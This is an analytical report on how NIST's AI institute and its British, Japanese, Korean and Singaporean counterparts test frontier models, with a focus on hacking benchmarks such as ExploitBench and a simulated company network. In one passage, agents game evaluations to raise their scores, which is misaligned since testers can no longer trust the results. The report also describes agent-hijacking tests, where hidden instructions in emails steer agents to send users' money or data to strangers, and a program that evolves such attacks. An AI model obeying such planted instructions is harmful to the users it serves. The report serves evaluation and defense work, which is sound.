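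Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the UK institute placed V4 between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, on 70 narrow hacking tests. The institute put the lag of V4 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, at four to seven months. The British and American estimates are fairly close, although the two institutes measured different things, since hacking makes up only a fifth of the American score.

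In the American test, the institute gave every model the same kind of agent and budget so that the scores would be comparable. It did not try to find the most V4 could do. The institute acknowledges that its scores on the bug-fixing test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and budgets. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by the developer. Such differences matter little for a ranking if they affect every model equally, but they could matter a great deal for a test of whether a model is dangerous.

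### Kimi K3, a week after release

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI had results by July 23, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web page code. The model is told about a flaw and tries to build an attack that exploits it. The score includes partial progress, such as crashing the program. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

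The most serious outcome is that an attacker can run any code. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. If the flaws are a random sample of similar ones, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. A test that counted only complete attacks would have scored it zero without measuring how close it came.

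The UK institute built the other test, The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is its most important result and is not apparent from its average. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but the success shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once it has a way in. The two best US models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack.

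The institutes tested the US models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. The public can't switch these off, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what a criminal could get from them today. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the institute left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove those refusals too.

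ExploitBench also shows how much a score can depend on the setup. The GLM-5.2 assessment reports a score of 21.4% for that model, with a standard error of 0.9 points, while the Kimi K3 assessment reports 24% for the same model. The second assessment does not explain the difference, which is nearly three standard errors. The stated margins probably omit some of the uncertainty from how testers run the model.

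Still, a week is much less than the 14 months ITL took to report on GenAI. The institutes were this fast because the tests, the agent software and the results for older models already existed.

### Where the methods came from

Inspect was probably the most useful thing the institute got from outside. By its *Fourth progress report* in 2024, UK AISI had made Inspect freely available and had agreed with its US counterpart to work interoperably. Before Inspect was available, a NIST team would have had to write or find its own agent software. By 2026, ITL's testers could have downloaded Inspect, rented processors and run much of the DeepSeek evaluation themselves, even with little experience of elicitation.

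The institute made five of the nine benchmarks in that evaluation, though it took the material for four of them from universities and student contests. OpenAI made two, and none of the nine came from ITL's older programs. Some of the institute's practices resemble NIST's, such as secret tasks, equal conditions and published margins of error, but Stanford's HELM team also ran every model under the same conditions, so these practices aren't clear evidence of ITL's influence. The institute most clearly follows ITL in how it writes guidance, publishing drafts and asking for comments as ITL did with the risk framework. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, offers findings on the reliability of agents.

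The institute also gained knowledge through partnerships. In a presentation to its advisers, NIST (2026) lists agreements with the safety organizations METR and SecureBio, the think tank RAND, the company Scale AI, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois. Some of these agreements give the institute access to private benchmarks.

The institute did its most original engineering for its tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Its staff built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also wrote a program that starts with a set of attacks, then repeatedly keeps the ones that work best and varies them.

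In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the institute tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. It chose the best attack for each situation using one set of cases and measured that attack's success on another, so that luck in the first set would not inflate the result. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The breeding program eventually did, though it needed more attempts than against other open-weight models.

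The institute went furthest beyond NIST's older work by having NIST's own employees search for the inputs that made a network misbehave. In TrojAI, contractors did that searching and NIST scored them.

The testers also had to deal with models that cheat. The institute has published research on agents that raise their scores in ways the testers did not intend, so that a high score no longer shows the ability being tested. Staff in NIST's older programs worried about human teams gaming a test, but a speech recognizer could not look for a way around the task. Dealing with the new problem requires people to review what an agent did, as well as better secrecy.

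### NIST AI 800-3 and its authors

NIST should have needed the least help with statistics, because it already had the Statistical Engineering Division. In February 2026 the institute and ITL published the report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3).

Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions. Suppose two models each score 60% on a benchmark of 100 questions, and testers ask every question ten times. Model A always gets the same 60 questions right and the other 40 wrong, while Model B has a 60% chance of getting any question right each time.

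| | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 4.9 points |
| Model B | √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) = 1.5 points | 1.5 points |

Testers would learn nothing new about Model A from more runs, because it would give the same answers again. But it might do better or worse on another 100 questions. For Model B, all questions are equally hard, so only the number of answers matters. Someone testing the hacking ability of a model like A should therefore spend money on new networks rather than repeated runs.

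Real models fall in between. Keller and colleagues analyzed 22 frontier models on three public benchmarks. They estimated both kinds of variation with generalized linear mixed models, which treat each question's difficulty as a random draw from a larger population of questions. The version of IRT that the institute uses is closely related. According to NIST's *New Report*, a set of the models averaged about 83% on two groups of tasks, reading tables and logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, as Model A does, but the table questions varied more in difficulty.

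On one benchmark, the mixed models and simpler methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed models had narrower margins of error. They also require more assumptions about the data, some of which testers can check. The analysis revealed a possible flaw in the benchmark, because the difficulty labels people gave the questions had little relation to how difficult the questions were for the AI models.

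Other fields had used mixed models for years, but few AI evaluators had. The institute still reports simple error margins for single benchmarks. For example, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the 285 hacking puzzles, with a stated error of 2.9 points, which matches √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285). By the argument in AI 800-3, that margin is fair for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) has six authors, and only one, Julia Sharp, belongs to NIST's long-standing statistics division. The title page lists the other five under the institute. Sharp is the division's acting chief and an expert in mixed models, according to the NIST staff page *Julia Sharp*. Sharp joined NIST only in 2023, after working as a professor at two universities.

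At least some of those five were recent arrivals. NIST created the staff page of the lead author, Andrew Keller, in October 2024 (NIST, *Andrew Keller*, 2024). Ryan Steed arrived in August 2025 after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon (Steed's web page, *Ryan Steed*). Stevie Bergman, who heads the institute's Applied Systems team, has a staff page dating from 2019 (NIST, *Stevie Bergman*, 2019) and so may have had an earlier connection with NIST.

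The institute's staff wrote most of the report, with help from the statistics division. The division's statisticians could very likely have written something similar, since they already knew the technique and the benchmarks were public. Nobody seems to have asked them to before the institute existed. Even if NIST had ruled out recruits from AI companies and safety organizations, it could still have brought in people from universities through fellowships, as Steed was.

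The institute has had trouble keeping such people. Four of the monitoring report's eight authors, including one who also worked on AI 800-3, had left NIST by the time the report came out in March 2026.

### Agreements with companies and security agencies

In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, under which the institute would test their models before release and do research with the companies. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. All of these agreements are voluntary.

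According to the presentation to NIST's advisers, such agreements can give the institute privileged access to models before and after release. They also waive the terms of service that would forbid it to attack a model's safeguards. In return, the institute advises the developer in confidence about the weaknesses it finds. Face recognition vendors, by contrast, got a free test and a public ranking.

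The institute chairs a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members include the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments responsible for defense, energy and homeland security. These agencies contribute knowledge of weapons and hacking that neither ITL nor most AI engineers had, and the institute passes findings back to them. This resembles NIST's earlier work for sponsors such as the FBI, which provided data and a reason for the test while NIST ran it.

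The arrangement also limits the institute's role. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the center leads "unclassified evaluations", so tests that require classified knowledge of weapons may have to take place elsewhere.

### A halt to publication

In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the institute to pause its public reports on models while they carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal. The order invited developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do what the institute was already doing.

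The institute published two assessments during the pause, both of Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated July 8 but gives a stock market value from July 17, so the institute probably finished it later. The Kimi K3 assessment followed on July 23. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to an Associated Press (AP) investigation carried by ABC News in November. The institute still published draft guidance on uplift studies later that month, so the halt seems to affect results about particular models more than advice on methods.

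The institute's director, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. An official said the department had always understood Fall's appointment to be interim. Officials expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by early November.

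Meanwhile the White House completed its own voluntary framework for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, August 4, 2026). Unless the White House publishes the framework, outsiders can't judge whether the tests have enough tasks or whether testers do enough to bring out a model's full ability.

Two former government officials who knew of the discussions told AP anonymously that the institute's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the institute, and AP did not report that anyone had changed a result.

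### What became of NIST's neutrality

NIST has a reputation as a neutral tester largely because it publishes every face recognition vendor's results, including the embarrassing ones. The institute did something similar in 2024, when it published reports on American models. The model assessments from 2025 and 2026 in its list of releases are all of Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. The Kimi K3 assessment refers to the leading American models without naming them.

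The institute also has a declared interest in the results of its tests, because its tasks include supporting the adoption of American AI and guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. A reader in another country could reasonably ask whether it would publish a finding that a Chinese model was safer or better than an American one.

The institute reported that V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and that publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. The institute and a second institute both found GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, which suggests that the American tests were not rigged. Selective publication is a greater worry, because officials can choose which results the public sees without altering any of them.

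Developers may care less than the public does about whether the institute can publish its results. They need a tester that will keep their secrets, and five large American companies had agreements with the institute by May 2026. Buyers, foreign governments and the people who defend computer networks need to see the results, so a neutral tester that can't publish is of little use to them.

In 2024 some NIST staff reportedly feared that recruits with ties to effective altruism would damage NIST's objectivity. Two years later the clearest threat to it came from political officials, and different hiring could not have prevented that. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) belongs to the same department and would have had to follow the same orders. ITL was still publishing face recognition results in the fall of 2026, probably because far less depended on them.

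## AI testing bodies built on existing institutes in other countries

Other governments set up institutes similar to NIST's around 2023 and staffed them in different ways, which gives indirect evidence of how NIST might have done without outside recruits. Britain hired largely from outside, while Japan, South Korea and Singapore built on organizations they already had.

| Country | Opened | Home | Staff | Hacking tests of its own | Models before release |
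|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | Science ministry | About 200 | Since 2023 | Yes |
| Japan | February 2024 | A government IT agency | About 30 | Published in October 2026 | Not known |
| Singapore | May 2024 | A university center | Not known | None known | Not known |
| South Korea | November 2024 | A national research institute | About 30 planned | By August 2026 | None by August 2026 |

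All four countries have a national measurement laboratory, but none put its AI institute there. Britain's is the National Physical Laboratory, and Japan's belongs to a research organization that is only a partner of the Japanese AI institute. So none of the four is an exact comparison for NIST building AI testing without the recruits.

### Britain

The British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and recruited its researchers largely from AI companies and universities. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. UK AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) put the British institute's staff at about 200 and the American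 institute's at about 60.

The British testers also get models before release and have tested some of them jointly with the Americans. On their simulated company network, one unreleased OpenAI model completed the whole 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026).

Britain's experience shows that a government can build a capable tester quickly by hiring from outside. The British government never gave the job to the National Physical Laboratory, so there is no evidence from this case that the laboratory would have failed.

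### Japan's score of 0.61

J-AISI is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), and twelve ministries and agencies take part in its work. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, came from IBM Japan and the insurer Sompo, where Murakami is still an executive (J-AISI 2026). The director's post is part-time. In its status report, J-AISI says that limits on civil servants' pay make hiring difficult. It also calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information rules, which makes it hard to respond quickly.

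In its first two years, J-AISI mostly wrote guides on subjects such as red-teaming, data quality and the job of a chief AI officer. In September 2025 it released free software for companies to evaluate their own AI systems. In March 2026 it still listed in-house AI evaluation among the abilities it had to develop.

Seven months later, J-AISI was publishing results from hacking tests. It used ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws that the American and British institutes had used to test Kimi K3 in July. A model can earn up to 16 points on each flaw, and all 16 if its attack can run any code. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80.

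J-AISI then tested the next version, GLM-5.3, which averaged 0.61. Its staff read the records of the runs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the scoring tool, so even a working attack would have earned nothing. They changed three settings at once. The software now sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step, kept new reasoning in the context, and explicitly turned on the reasoning mode. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives the results:

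| Model | Average with the first settings | Average with the new settings | Tasks at the most serious level, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 | 8 |

With the first settings, J-AISI would have concluded that the new model was much worse at hacking than the old one. The corrected score is close to the developer's figure of about 8.7. The American institute reported about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while J-AISI generally allowed one. The corrected run cost an estimated $679 in model fees and took about 74 hours.

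This is probably the best evidence from any of these countries that a small institute inside an existing agency can learn elicitation. The staff noticed that a low score was their own fault, found the cause in the records and fixed it.

They also had several advantages that a NIST team would have lacked in 2023. Carnegie Mellon had already built the test. Other people had reported that GLM-5.3 was good at writing attacks, so a score below its predecessor's was obviously suspicious. The failure was also extreme, and the staff might have accepted the result if the settings had lowered the model's score by two points instead of nearly eight. They still don't know how much each of the three changes mattered. New recruits may also have done some of the work, since a government plan in December 2025 called for roughly doubling J-AISI's staff.

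The models in these tests were already public. J-AISI signed memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026), but such memoranda do not necessarily promise early access. iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reported in November 2026 that Japan would ask American AI companies for early data on software flaws, which is less than access to the models themselves.

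### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's institute belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) and began with eight people on loan from ETRI. It planned to have 18 staff by January 2025 and eventually about 30 (Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*). At its opening, 24 companies, universities and research institutes agreed to work with it.

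The institute published its first safety evaluation of a model in December 2025, about 13 months after it opened. It tested Kanana Essence 1.5, from the Korean company Kakao, with its own evaluation tools, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*. By August 2026 it had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, some of them for offensive hacking.

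They had not tested any of the 42 before release. Money Today reports that South Korea has no legal or institutional channel for companies to submit unreleased models for inspection. Better testers would not solve that problem. The institute received sharply more money for 2026, and its director planned to spend it on testing capacity and on partnerships with groups such as the American company Scale AI (Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*), even though the institute had started with a national laboratory's staff.

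Singapore started testing ordinary AI products early. It introduced its AI Verify testing framework in 2022, later extended it to generative AI and worked with NIST to map it onto NIST's framework, according to TechNode Global. In May 2024 it made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency behind AI Verify, works with the center and helps fund it (IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026)).

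Six months later Singapore was leading an international test of a model with the American and British institutes. But its work has mostly concerned failures in everyday use, such as an agent leaking personal data during a routine task. Singapore also wants private companies to do more of the testing. In May 2026 it announced a scheme to accredit firms that look for weaknesses in AI products, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Testing of this kind is much closer to ITL's ARIA program than to a dangerous-capability evaluation.

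### A joint test of AI agents

The international network of institutes has run three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, published in February 2025, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third and largest, which tested agents. Eight countries and the European Commission took part. The United States did not, although the testers used the American institute's version of one benchmark.

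Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in English and their translations into eight other languages, along with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but came with a hijacking attempt, such as hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A model failed if it carried out any part of a harmful action or refused a harmless task.

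The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one 23%. These figures reflect both the agents' safety and their skill. The Canadian team, which checked the Farsi results, found that hidden instructions were less likely to succeed in Farsi than in English, apparently because the agents were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. The team expects the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

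Two other models graded the agents' behavior, and then people graded it too. One model disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient. One task required an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and both models classified it as harmless. NIST's search and translation groups had decades of experience with this kind of disagreement and could have helped from the start.

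Britain led the part on hacking. The British, Australian and European Commission teams tested two open-weight models on 119 hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks, with ten attempts at each puzzle, and changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the scores. Korean, Canadian and Kenyan researchers helped analyze the results.

Most of the changes made little difference. One model used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark, but doubling the allowance hardly helped because the model was mostly repeating itself.

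Faults in the test itself seem to have mattered more. A keyword search found signs of missing files, dead connections and similar problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which alone made four of ten attempts fail. Seah and colleagues think a better model would have found ways around most of these faults, but the scores were probably too low.

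Singapore, which had built on existing institutions, led the work on everyday risks, translation and human grading. Britain, which had hired from outside, led the work on hacking and on scoring agents fairly. Work at NIST was divided in roughly the same way between ITL and the institute. This pattern may reflect how each body was built, but with only two lead countries, it could easily reflect what each government cared about.

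### How far the comparison carries

The experience of Japan and South Korea suggests that an existing institute can learn to test for dangerous capabilities, but that this takes a while. South Korea's institute was testing models' hacking abilities within 21 months of opening, and Japan's J-AISI published its first results from ExploitBench about 32 months after opening. Britain started testing in the year it set up its taskforce.

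The whole delay can't be put down to a lack of skill. J-AISI had about a seventh of the British institute's staff. Its government had asked it for guides, standards and help for businesses, and it delivered them. The director of South Korea's institute promised at the start that it would not be a regulator or an obstacle to Korean companies abroad. None of this shows how well either institute's staff could have tested a frontier model for hacking ability in 2024 if they had been given the model and the task.

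Access to models depends on politics as well as on the testers' skill. During 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with the British institute until American officials had assessed them. In October Britain's AI minister said the institute would keep its early access and had received Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model too risky for public release (Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*). A Korean or Singaporean institute with equally good staff would have had less bargaining power.

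NIST might have been faster than the Asian institutes, because it had a much longer record of testing AI than IPA or ETRI and American AI companies were close by. But it would also have had to start earlier, when there was less existing work to borrow. By the time J-AISI ran its hacking tests, it could download a benchmark, compare its scores with other people's and read the joint exercises' findings about agents. British and American testers, many of them outside recruits, had produced much of that material. If every government had relied on its existing staff in 2023, all of them would probably have taken longer.

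The evidence is also mostly about hacking. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists AI help with chemical and biological weapons among the risks the institute wants to evaluate, but J-AISI's work with GLM-5.3 doesn't show how an IT agency would find the biologists and chemists for such a test.
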